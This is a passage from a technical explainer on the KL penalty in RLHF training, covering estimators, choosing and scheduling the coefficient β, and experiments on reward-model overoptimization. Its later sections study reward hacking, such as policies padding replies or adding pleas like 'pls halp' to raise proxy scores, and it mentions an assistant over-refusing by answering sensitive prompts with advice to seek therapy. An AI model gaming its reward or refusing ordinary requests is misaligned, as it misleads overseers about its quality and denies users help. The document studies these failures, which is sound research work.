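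Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable arrangements, $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss, on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored higher with $k_1$ in the reward, by a relative 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on science. Llama's gain was larger on mathematics (15.94%) than on science (3.65%), so the results are not clear evidence that correct gradients help a model generalize.

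In a shorter test at β = 0.1, Shah and colleagues also put each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which makes the gradient unbiased. Both versions did better than $k_3$ in the loss alone. $k_3$ in both places did best on the science questions, so the problem with using it only in the loss seems to be the missing half of its gradient.

Liu and colleagues got a less favorable result for the correct gradient. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO at β = 0.5 and compared $k_2$ and $k_3$ in the loss. $k_2$ held the policy closer to the reference, but its average score on mathematics benchmarks was 29.6, against 31.4 for $k_3$ and 41.4 with no penalty. Both papers compare estimators at the same β rather than at the same distance from the reference, and the same β can restrain the policy more with one estimator than with another. In both, scores tended to be higher when the restraint was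 weaker, so some of the differences in score may come from the strength of the penalty rather than the accuracy of its gradient. The stronger argument for $k_1$ in the reward is that it optimizes the stated objective.

Everything so far assumes that the current policy generated the replies. Large training runs are often asynchronous, meaning some machines generate replies with a slightly old copy of the policy while others update the weights. In that case, none of the four arrangements gives an unbiased gradient for the KL between whole replies. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, with β = 0.005 and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 (roughly, how many updates old the generating copy may be).

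Training became unstable without a penalty, with $k_1$ in the loss, and with $k_3$ in the reward. It stayed stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss. Stability followed the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10, and $k_1$ in the reward again gave the better final model on every evaluation. So even a very small penalty can help when the replies are stale, although Shah and colleagues got their best result without one in a synchronous run on a code-reasoning task.

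The standard way to correct for stale replies is to multiply each reply's contribution to the average by an importance ratio, which is the reply's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. PPO already applies this ratio to the reward, with a limit on the ratio's size, so a penalty included in the reward is weighted the same way. Liu and colleagues found that GRPO-style code commonly omits the ratio from a penalty in the loss.

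### Reducing the noise

The noise in $k_1$ comes partly from which token the policy samples. In the three-token example, the estimate is 0.69, −1.39 or 0.13 depending on the token. The model already computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so the code could take the exact average at that position and get 0.26 every time.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes an estimator that still uses text sampled from the policy, but sums over the whole vocabulary at each position. This is an example of Rao–Blackwellization, which replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already known. The estimator is unbiased, and its variance is never higher than that of $k_1$, a guarantee that $k_3$ lacks. Some noise remains because each sum depends on the sampled text before that position.

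Amini and colleagues tested this estimator while training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, and it gave the steadiest estimates of the methods they compared. They also derived a matching gradient estimator, which made training more stable and more often produced models with the best reward for their KL. The method needs no extra passes through the models, but the code has to handle a whole vocabulary of probabilities at each position instead of one number. Differentiating the exact per-token sums directly would leave out each token's effect on later tokens.

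Another way to limit the noise is to clip the log ratio at a threshold τ, so that values above τ count as τ and values below −τ count as −τ. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) shows that a smaller τ reduces the sampling error but also changes the objective, which introduces a bias that more data cannot remove. With τ = 2, the penalty on the row of exclamation marks would be 2β instead of 3.91β each time it is used, and would not increase if the row became even more likely. Clipping therefore weakens the penalty most on the replies that have moved furthest, which are often the ones the penalty is meant to discourage.

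They recommend choosing τ so that the code clips a certain fraction of replies, which is smaller for larger batches. At 95% confidence, with 1,024 prompts and eight replies to each, their formula clips the most extreme 13%. With 16 prompts, it sets τ to zero, which removes the penalty. The formula comes from a worst-case bound on how accurately a batch measures the objective for a fixed policy, so it is a doubtful guide to training with small batches.

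### Checks for an implementer

The easiest way to check the penalty code is to run it on a problem small enough to solve exactly. In the three-token example, the updates averaged over many samples should be close to −0.216, +0.165 and +0.051. The test also needs replies of two or more tokens, because a one-token reply can't show whether the code omits a token's effect on later ones. Shah and colleagues ran this kind of test on short binary sequences, and only $k_1$ in the reward had a consistently small bias.

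The next test is to set the reward to zero, start the policy away from the reference, and check whether the KL falls. When Tang and Munos did this with 100 possible replies, the KL fell with the correct gradient, fell more slowly with $k_3$ in the loss, and rose with $k_1$ in the loss. Passing this test doesn't show that the gradient is correct, because a forward KL penalty also brings the policy back to the reference when there is no reward.

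During the real run, the training code should log the average $k_1$ over whole replies, whichever estimator it trains with. Logging $k_3$ as well is useful. The two differ by $\rho - 1$, which should average zero, so a $k_3$ that stays well below $k_1$ suggests that the batches are missing rare tokens on which the policy has fallen far below the reference. It can also mean that the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens while the code computes log probabilities without accounting for the cutoff. If the code clips, it should also log how often.

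If a run reuses old replies, the importance ratio should multiply the penalty as well as the reward. It also matters whether the code sums the penalty over a reply or averages it over tokens, because summing makes the same β 1,000 times stronger for a 1,000-token reply. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, advises recording the estimator, its placement and how the code averages the loss, since the TRL, veRL and Open-R1 libraries have different defaults and can give different results for the same recipe. It recommends keeping the penalty in the reward until libraries correct the $k_3$ loss. In veRL, according to Shah and colleagues, that means turning on the option to use the KL in the reward and setting the penalty type to "kl", the library's name for $k_1$.

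## Setting the coefficient and changing it during training

With a β of 0.05, each nat of KL divergence from the reference subtracts 0.05 from the policy's reward. How strong this penalty is depends on the scale of the reward and how the code calculates the KL, so it makes sense to settle both before tuning β.

### A procedure for choosing β

The effect of a given KL coefficient β depends on the scale of the rewards, so it helps to set that scale first. The simplest way is to score a few thousand replies from the reference model, compute the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and use them to rescale every reward for the rest of the run. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) recipe also standardizes its scores, partly to balance them against the KL penalty. GRPO rescales within each group of replies instead, so the same β restrains the policy about half as much on a prompt where one reply in 16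 is correct as on one where half are.

Next, decide whether to sum the KL over a reply or average it over tokens. Averaging divides the effective β by 500 for a 500-token reply but only by 50 for a 50-token one, so longer replies pay less for each nat. It also lets a policy lower its penalty by padding, since extra tokens on which the two models agree bring the average down. Summing matches the objective and avoids both problems. (GRPO's usual loss averages over tokens too, but it does the same to the reward term, so within a reply the two keep their proportions.)

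The next step is to try several values spaced by a constant factor. For normally distributed rewards, halving β quadruples the KL of the target policy. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, a β of 0.22 corresponds to about 10 nats and a β of 0.1 to 50. These are only starting guesses, because most runs stop well before they reach the target. The Allen Institute's *Tulu 3* (2024) tried 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, and in some experiments also 0.005 and 0.001. Comparing very small values may not be worthwhile, because *iGRPO* (2026) reports only marginal gains over no penalty from values between 0.0001 and 0.001.

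The learning rate and the length of training also affect how far the policy moves, so a β that works at one learning rate may fail at another. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI researchers mainly tuned the coefficient and the learning rate. They chose the coefficient ad hoc, aiming for a range of KL that seemed reasonable, and used 0.02 for most runs. Runs with different random seeds can end at different KLs, so it is worth running each of the last few candidate settings more than once.

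Held-out quality is a better basis than proxy reward for choosing among the runs. At the exact optimum, expected reward can only rise as β falls, so choosing by proxy reward would always favor the smallest β in the sweep. Human ratings are the most direct alternative. Ouyang and colleagues used them to compare values for InstructGPT and found that the best were around 0.01 to 0.02, while 0 and 2 both gave poor results. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) selected 0.02 and 0.03 because those runs improved according to a gold reward model, a separate scorer that stands in for human judgment.

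*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a check that required fewer resources, which Anthropic used for its assistant. The researchers split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against one reward model and used the other only to score it. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the held-out model gave lower scores. This gap is a useful warning, but the check can miss flaws that both reward models share.

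The held-out measure should also differ in kind from the reward. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters. With the smaller one, overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank, while the larger one still worked at lower values and did better at them. But scores on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4, were highest at the lowest β, even as scores on grade-school mathematics fell. The reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, so high scores on the benchmark and high reward reflected much the same qualities. Tuning β on AlpacaEval 2 alone would have led to a worse general model.

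*Tulu 3* reports a similar result with automatically checked rewards. Some of its 8-billion-parameter runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems included in the training task, compared with 87.6% for the released model, but those runs did worse on other tests and had lower averages. *Euston* (2026), which trains a model not to go along with false mathematical statements, treats its test of general abilities as essential because it uses a β of 0.001.

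### Trying other values without retraining

A sweep needs a training run for each value. Tianlin Liu, Shangmin Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, showed how to approximate other values from a single run. The idea follows from the formula for the target. If training at β reached its target, then dividing the policy's probabilities by the reference's recovers $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant. Raising that ratio to a power λ gives $e^{\lambda r/\beta}$, which is the multiplier for a coefficient of β/λ. So

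$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}\; \pi_{\beta}(y \mid x)^{\lambda}$$

In the earlier three-reply example, the target at β = 1 was 0.32, 0.57 and 0.11. Setting λ = 2 changes these probabilities to 0.08, 0.38 and 0.54, which is exactly the target at β = 0.5. Setting λ = 0.5 gives 0.47, 0.50 and 0.03, the target at β = 2.

For real text, the code runs both models at each position and mixes their logits, with weight 1 − λ on the reference and λ on the policy. This is an approximation, because rescaling the probabilities at every token gives a different distribution from rescaling them once over whole replies. It also roughly doubles the compute needed to generate text. Practitioners can train once, compare several values of λ on held-out prompts, and retrain at the β that corresponds to the most promising λ.

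Values of λ below 1 are safer than values above 1 because they interpolate between the reference model and the trained policy. Values above 1 extrapolate past the trained policy, so any quirks it picked up in training grow along with the reward. If the training run didn't finish, the policy's probabilities don't yet reflect the β it was trained with, so λ no longer corresponds to a known coefficient.

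### Values in published recipes

The KL coefficients in six published recipes range from 0.001 to 0.05. Ouyang and colleagues, Anthropic's paper, *Llama 2* and *Tulu 3* use PPO, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) use GRPO.

| Model | β | Reward | Details that affect the strength of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.02 | Reward-model score, shifted so that human demonstrations average 0 | Penalty in the reward, at each token |
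| Anthropic's 2022 assistant | 0.001 | Raw reward-model score | Penalty in the reward |
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 0.01 | Standardized reward-model score | Penalty in the reward |
| Llama 2, 34B and 70B | 0.005 | Standardized reward-model score | Penalty in the reward |
| DeepSeekMath, 7B | 0.04 | Reward-model score, rescaled within each group | Penalty in the loss; replies of up to 1,024 tokens |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 0.05 | 10 for a correct answer, otherwise 0 | Penalty in the reward; replies of up to 2,048 tokens |
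| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.001 | Automatic checks of answer and format, rescaled within each group | Penalty in the loss; replies of up to 32,768 tokens, later 65,536; new reference every 400 steps |

It would be a mistake to rank these penalties by the second column. Tülu 3's β is the largest, but a correct answer earns 10. With a reward of 1 the equivalent β would be 0.005. (For the 70-billion-parameter version, *Tulu 3* gives the value as 0.07 in one place and 0.7 in another, so that model is not in the table.)

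DeepSeekMath used a β 40 times as large as R1-Zero's, but R1-Zero allowed replies at least 32 times as long. If both policies drift by the same KL per token and both penalties are summed over the whole reply, the penalty on a reply of maximum length would be about 41 times the per-token KL for DeepSeekMath (0.04 × 1,024) and 33 times for R1-Zero at its first length limit (0.001 × 32,768). The two penalties are about equally strong by this measure.

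But R1-Zero's reference was also replaced every 400 steps, which divides its 10,400 training steps into 26 stretches. If the policy had reached the target in every stretch, the result would match training once with β = 0.001/26, or about 0.00004. It surely did not reach the target every time, but the penalty still limited total drift much less than 0.001 suggests.

Anthropic's penalty had little effect. The KL usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty subtracted at most about 0.1 from the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 0.1 means people would prefer the higher-scoring reply 52.5% of the time. Anthropic's researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary. In a run like this, the learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the policy drifts from the reference model, so copying β without also copying them would be risky.

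The right β also depends on the shape of the reward. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) passes the reward through a function that levels off at high scores. Once a reply is good enough, moving further from the reference model adds little reward, so a smaller β produced the same KL as with the untransformed reward.

Llama 2 and *WARC-Bench* (2025) both use a smaller β for larger models. *WARC-Bench*, which trains models to operate websites, uses 0.10 at 7 billion parameters and 0.03 at 72 billion. These choices don't establish a rule about model size, because neither recipe isolates the effect of β. *WARC-Bench* also changed the PPO clipping threshold and the number of updates between the two sizes.

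### Signs that β is too high or too low

At the exact optimum, reward rises with KL at a rate of β units per nat. In the three-reply example, moving from the β = 0.5 target to the β = 0.25 target raises reward by 0.98 units and KL by 2.51 nats. That is 0.39 units per nat, which lies between the two coefficients, as expected. If reward in a real run is still rising by much more than β per nat when training ends, the penalty was not what held the policy back, and a longer run at the same β would move it further from the reference model.

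When β is too high, the KL levels off near zero, the reward hardly improves, and samples read like the reference model's. Lowering β then improves held-out quality. A learning rate that is too low, or a reward that barely varies between replies, can produce the same symptoms. The check above helps separate these cases. If reward per nat has already fallen to about β, the penalty is the likely cause.

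When β is too low, the clearest sign is a proxy reward that keeps rising while held-out quality falls. Scores may also rise on the trained task and fall on others, as in *Tulu 3*, where a larger KL typically went with a lower average score. Replies may also grow longer, repeat stock phrases or fail to end. Lambert says a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model, so it is worth checking the code before raising β.

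A single β can be too high for some prompts and too low for others. At one stage, Anthropic's RLHF policies gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness. Raising β would have limited optimization for both. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

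### Adjusting β to hit a target KL

Because runs with the same β can end at quite different KLs, Ziegler and colleagues sometimes chose the KL they wanted and let the code adjust β during training:

$$e = \max\big(-0.2,\ \min(0.2,\ d/d^{*} - 1)\big), \qquad \beta_{\text{new}} = \beta_{\text{old}}\,(1 + K e)$$

Here $d$ is the measured KL, $d^{*}$ is the target, and $e$ is the relative error, which the code limits to between −0.2 and 0.2. $K$ sets how fast β responds, and they used $K = 0.1$.

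Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the code clips to 0.2, so β grows by 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. About 35 such steps double it. At 6.6 nats the error is 0.1 and β grows by 1%. When the KL is below the target, β shrinks in the same way. Because β keeps changing until the error is zero, the KL can settle only at the target.

Clipping prevents one noisy measurement from changing β much, but it also makes the controller slow to correct a bad starting value. If β starts at a tenth of the right value, the controller needs at least 116 steps to correct it, and the KL may rise well above the target in the meantime. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) used the same controller with $K$ = 0.2, which doubles β in about 18 steps at the maximum error.

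Ziegler and colleagues set KL targets of 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description. For summarization they used fixed coefficients of 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts. Practitioners later mostly went back to fixed coefficients. According to Lambert, the TRL library has removed its adaptive controller, and the Allen Institute's open-instruct code uses a fixed β of 0.05.

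A likely reason is that a good target KL is no easier to know in advance than a good β. Six nats was chosen for continuations of 24 tokens, so it is little help in choosing a target for a reasoning model that writes thousands. The controller also pushes the policy toward the target KL even when moving further has no benefit. If the policy has found all the reward it can at 3 nats, the controller keeps lowering β until the policy moves further, and the extra movement may come from exploiting flaws in the reward model. With a fixed β, the policy moves further only when the gain in reward outweighs the added KL penalty. The controller is still useful for experiments that need several policies at the same KL.

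Some recipes change β on a schedule instead. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) lowers it linearly from 1.0 to 0.075 over 2,500 steps, which keeps the policy close to the reference model at first and then lets it move further away. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) raises it from 0.001 in the first stage of GRPO to 0.01 in the second, so that training on harder problems doesn't pull the model far from what it has already learned. Both papers show that training with a schedule can work, but neither compares its schedule with a fixed value, so they don't show that a schedule helps.

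### Penalizing some tokens less than others

An ordinary penalty applies the same β at every token. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, argue that it should be weaker where the reference is unsure. They multiply each token's log ratio by a weight

$$w = \left(\frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}\right)^{k}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the reference's prediction at that position, $H_{\max}$ is the largest possible entropy, and $k$ is an exponent to tune. If the reference is certain of the next token, $w$ is 1 and the full penalty applies. If it considers every token equally likely, $w$ is 0.

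They tested this by training a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to 7 digits, writing out each step, and then using reinforcement learning to teach it to add 8-digit numbers. The only reward was 1 for a correct final answer. Most of the working was the same as for shorter numbers, but at a few tokens the model tended to treat the number as if it were shorter. A mistake at any of these tokens always led to a wrong answer.

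The reference's certainty (the fraction in brackets) was also about 0.13 lower at these critical tokens than at others. If certainty is close to 1 at the other tokens, an exponent of 10 would cut the penalty at the critical ones to about a quarter and leave the rest almost unchanged.

The model trained with the weighted penalty learned 8-digit addition significantly better than the model trained with the standard penalty. With the weighted penalty, the probability of the right choice at two critical tokens rose and stayed high, whereas with the standard penalty it often fell back to where it had started. The advantage held for exponents across several orders of magnitude.

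This result clearly shows that a penalty can block exactly the changes a task needs, but it comes from a tiny model on a task where the reference model's uncertainty happens to mark its mistakes. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that the weight doesn't help when the reference is confidently wrong, because the full penalty still applies. In ordinary writing, a language model is also often uncertain because many continuations are acceptable, as with the first word of a story. A weaker penalty there makes it easier for the policy to settle on one of them.

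### Staying near the current policy as well

PPO's limit on the importance ratio keeps each update near the current policy, while the KL penalty pulls toward the reference. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the two restrictions increasingly conflict as the current policy moves away from the reference, because each update has to stay close to both. They propose a single penalty with two parts:

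$$\beta\big[\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi_t$ is the current policy, and α sets the balance between them. Adding the two log ratios gives $\ln \pi - \ln(\pi_0^{\alpha}\pi_t^{1-\alpha})$. So, apart from a constant, this is an ordinary KL penalty toward a mixture of the two models, the same kind of mixture that decoding-time realignment uses.

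For the row of exclamation marks, which the starting model writes 1% of the time and the current policy 50% of the time, α = 0.1 puts the anchor at 39%. The anchor therefore follows the policy most of the way. If training continues until the policy stops changing, then $\pi$ and $\pi_t$ are the same, and solving for the policy gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/(\alpha\beta)}$$

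This is the usual target with αβ in place of β. The second part of the penalty slows the policy's change without affecting where it ends up. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the long-run coefficient is 0.005, ignoring reward normalization during training. With α = 0, no penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model in the long run.

He et al. first added this penalty to PPO on a helpfulness task, using Qwen2-72B-Instruct to judge replies to 1,000 test prompts. Ordinary PPO beat the starting model 80.9% of the time. PPO with the two-part penalty beat it 88.4% of the time without clipping and 90.4% with clipping. They then built a simpler algorithm, DAR, which samples replies and trains on them as in supervised fine-tuning, giving more weight to better replies and less to those with low probability under the starting model. Across summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness, DAR beat the starting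 model 92.4% of the time on average, compared with 85.2% for GRPO. Most of that lead came from summarization (98.3% and 83.0%), and the two were almost level on harmlessness.

These win rates are good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence for the explanation. He and colleagues also report that DAR achieves higher reward at a given KL, but they measure DAR's KL with the two-part formula. Because the current policy is always nearby, this KL can be far smaller than the KL from the starting model, so the comparison favors DAR. Some of the gain may come from a lower long-run coefficient.

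Their test of α fits that reading. With β fixed at 0.05, lowering α steadily improved performance and made replies longer. At α = 0, the replies became needlessly long, and 8% lacked the token that marks the end of a reply.

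## Testing whether the penalty slows reward hacking

Choosing β carefully matters only if staying near the reference limits reward hacking, in which a policy raises its proxy reward (the score it trains on) without improving its replies. To test this, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization policies at a range of KL coefficients against an early version of their reward model, then had labelers compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, labelers liked them much less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with their preferences.

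One of these policies ended up 250 nats from the reference. The summaries were meant to stay under 48 tokens, so that is more than 5 nats per token, which means the policy typically gave each token it wrote about 180 times the probability that the reference did. For a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics, its summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Several other samples end with "pls halp", possibly because the reward model gave higher scores to pleas for help. A later 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored human summaries higher about two times in three when "What should I do?" was added to the end, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice.

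Policies far from the reference can be very bad, but this doesn't show that the penalty itself helps, because training for fewer steps also keeps a policy close. A better test compares policies at the same KL from the reference. If the penalty does more than limit KL, it should raise the reward–KL frontier, the curve of the best true reward reached at each KL.

### Replacing people with a gold reward model

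Measuring that curve takes far more human judgments than most researchers can afford. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score, called the gold reward, as the ground truth.

Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the reply with the higher gold score as better. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They started with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy that had been trained by supervised fine-tuning on InstructGPT's human demonstrations. They then optimized this policy against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

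The experiments used two optimization methods, PPO and best-of-n. The PPO runs had no KL penalty except in a separate sweep. Best-of-n draws n replies from the starting policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. It needs no training, and its KL from the starting policy is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 nats for n = 1,000.

In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these curves fitted the gold reward well:

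$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \ln d), \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

The α and β are constants fitted to the data, and neither is the penalty coefficient. The starting policy's gold reward is zero by definition, and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using n up to 1,000, then checked its predictions up to n = 60,000, a KL of about 10 nats. The RL curve has an infinite slope at its start, so it can't be right for very small KLs.

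### Where the gold reward peaks

To find the peak of each curve, set its slope to zero. For RL the slope is $\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \ln d - \beta_{\text{RL}}$, which gives

$$d^{*}_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^{*}_{\text{RL}}) = \beta_{\text{RL}}\, d^{*}_{\text{RL}}$$

For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha_{\text{bon}} - 2\beta_{\text{bon}} d$, so

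$$d^{*}_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^{*}_{\text{bon}}) = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}^2}{4\beta_{\text{bon}}}$$

(One of the paper's captions calls α/2β the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

With made-up constants $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ = 1 and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at $d = e^{1.5}$ = 4.48, a KL divergence of 20 nats, where it equals 0.4 × 4.48 = 1.79.

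| KL from the starting policy (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 6.32 | 1.66 |
| 50 | 7.07 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

The top is quite flat. Stopping anywhere between 10 and 40 nats loses less than 8% of the peak. But the gold reward falls all the way back to its starting value at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the peak KL, whatever the constants. For best-of-n with $\alpha_{\text{bon}}$ = 1 and $\beta_{\text{bon}}$ = 0.2, the peak comes at $d$ = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes n of about 1,400. (PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n to get a similar improvement.)

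Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to the policy's replies becoming unlike those the proxy was trained on, so that patterns which held there, such as longer answers being better, stop holding. A KL penalty is supposed to prevent this. Noise in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, with the gold reward and the noise normally distributed with the same variance, selecting replies by proxy score would raise the gold reward by half a point for every point of proxy reward, and the gold reward would never go down.

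A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, overoptimized about as much as the smaller one. It gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was about the same.

### What the penalty did to the curve

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several KL coefficients. At a given KL from the reference model, the gold reward was the same whichever coefficient they used. Larger coefficients only made the KL level off sooner, so the penalty acted like early stopping. In the invented example, a coefficient that halts the policy at 20 nats gives a gold reward of 1.79, the highest any coefficient can reach, and one that halts it at 50 nats gives 1.54.

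The penalty raised the proxy reward reached at a given KL. This is expected, since the exact optimum of the penalized objective has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same KL from the reference model. In this experiment the penalty did not measurably raise the gold reward at a given KL, so it widened the gap between the two rewards. Gao and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of all their other runs.

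They also warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. The warning should be taken seriously because PPO's limit on each update also slows the drift from the starting model, so even their runs with a coefficient of zero were restrained. They couldn't say why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. The sweep also used only one policy size and one proxy size, and a gold reward model that resembles its proxies may share weaknesses with them that people would notice.

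Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the sweep with newer models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with GRPO, using a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge that scores without reasoning first to provide the reward, and the much larger gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They tried penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and found similar reward hacking at every one. They compared runs by penalty weight rather than by KL, so the results don't show whether the penalty changed the gold score reached at a given KL. The results suggest that even a weight of 0.1, which is 2.5 times DeepSeekMath's, can fail to limit reward hacking even in the way that stopping training early would.

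### Longer replies are a cheap hack

Some kinds of reward hacking hardly move the policy from the reference. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied the best-known example, writing longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack Exchange (technical answers) and RLCD (synthetic dialogue).

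To separate the effect of length on reward from other effects, researchers sorted replies into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. The rest of the gain came from a shift toward longer replies. The researchers then raised the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12, and went no higher because larger values kept training from converging.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
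|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before RL | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens, coefficient 0.04 | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average tokens, coefficient 0.12 | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length, 0.04 | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Share of reward gain not due to length, 0.12 | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

Tripling the coefficient cut length a great deal on WebGPT, hardly at all on Stack Exchange, and not at all on RLCD. The improvement in WebGPT's last row is also smaller than it looks, because the gain within bins rose only from 0.02 to 0.03 while the total gain fell from 0.82 to 0.20. In all three settings, simulated human judges preferred the replies from the lower coefficient in 55% to 57% of comparisons.

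The penalty does little to stop a policy from writing longer replies. Suppose the reference ends its reply with probability 0.2 after each sentence. A policy that always continues past five such points, but otherwise writes as the reference would, adds 5 × −ln 0.8 = 1.1 nats. This lowers the reward by 0.045 at a coefficient of 0.04, and by 0.13 at 0.12. Many reward models give long answers higher scores, which can easily outweigh that reduction. When people improved a summary by shortening it, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model scored the new version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while people preferred it about three-quarters of the time.

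Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length, which was highest at a target number of tokens. Length is a very poor proxy for quality, and here the penalty did help. On RLCD, judges preferred the length-trained policy to the starting model 64% of the time with the penalty and 51% without it. On WebGPT the figures were 56% and 53%, and on Stack Exchange 59% and 58%. The researchers guess that repetitive padding has a high KL, so the penalty pushes the policy to get longer by adding description instead. That seems plausible, but the RLCD comparison is not clean. The run without a penalty averaged 163 tokens against a target of 120, so it may also have been worse at earning the length reward.

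### Experiments in which the penalty helped

The best evidence for the penalty comes from a paper that proposes to replace it. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared training with no regularization, with a KL penalty, and with their own method, which maximizes

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\, \|\nabla J(\phi)\|^2$$

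where $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights, $J$ is the average proxy reward, and γ sets the strength. The second term penalizes steep slopes, so it favors flat regions, where small changes to the weights make little difference to the reward. In practice, the code computes the gradient, nudges the weights a tiny step along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference to steer away from places where the slope is growing. This needs no reference model.

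The idea is that reward hacks tend to sit on narrow peaks in the proxy reward. If two nearly identical answers get very different scores, and true quality changes smoothly, then at least part of the difference must be an error in the proxy. A policy on a narrow peak produces many such pairs. The proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which doesn't describe a model choosing tokens, so support for the method has to come from the experiments, which used Qwen2.5 models.

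| Task and model size | Before RL | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K with a judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K with a judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K with rules, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
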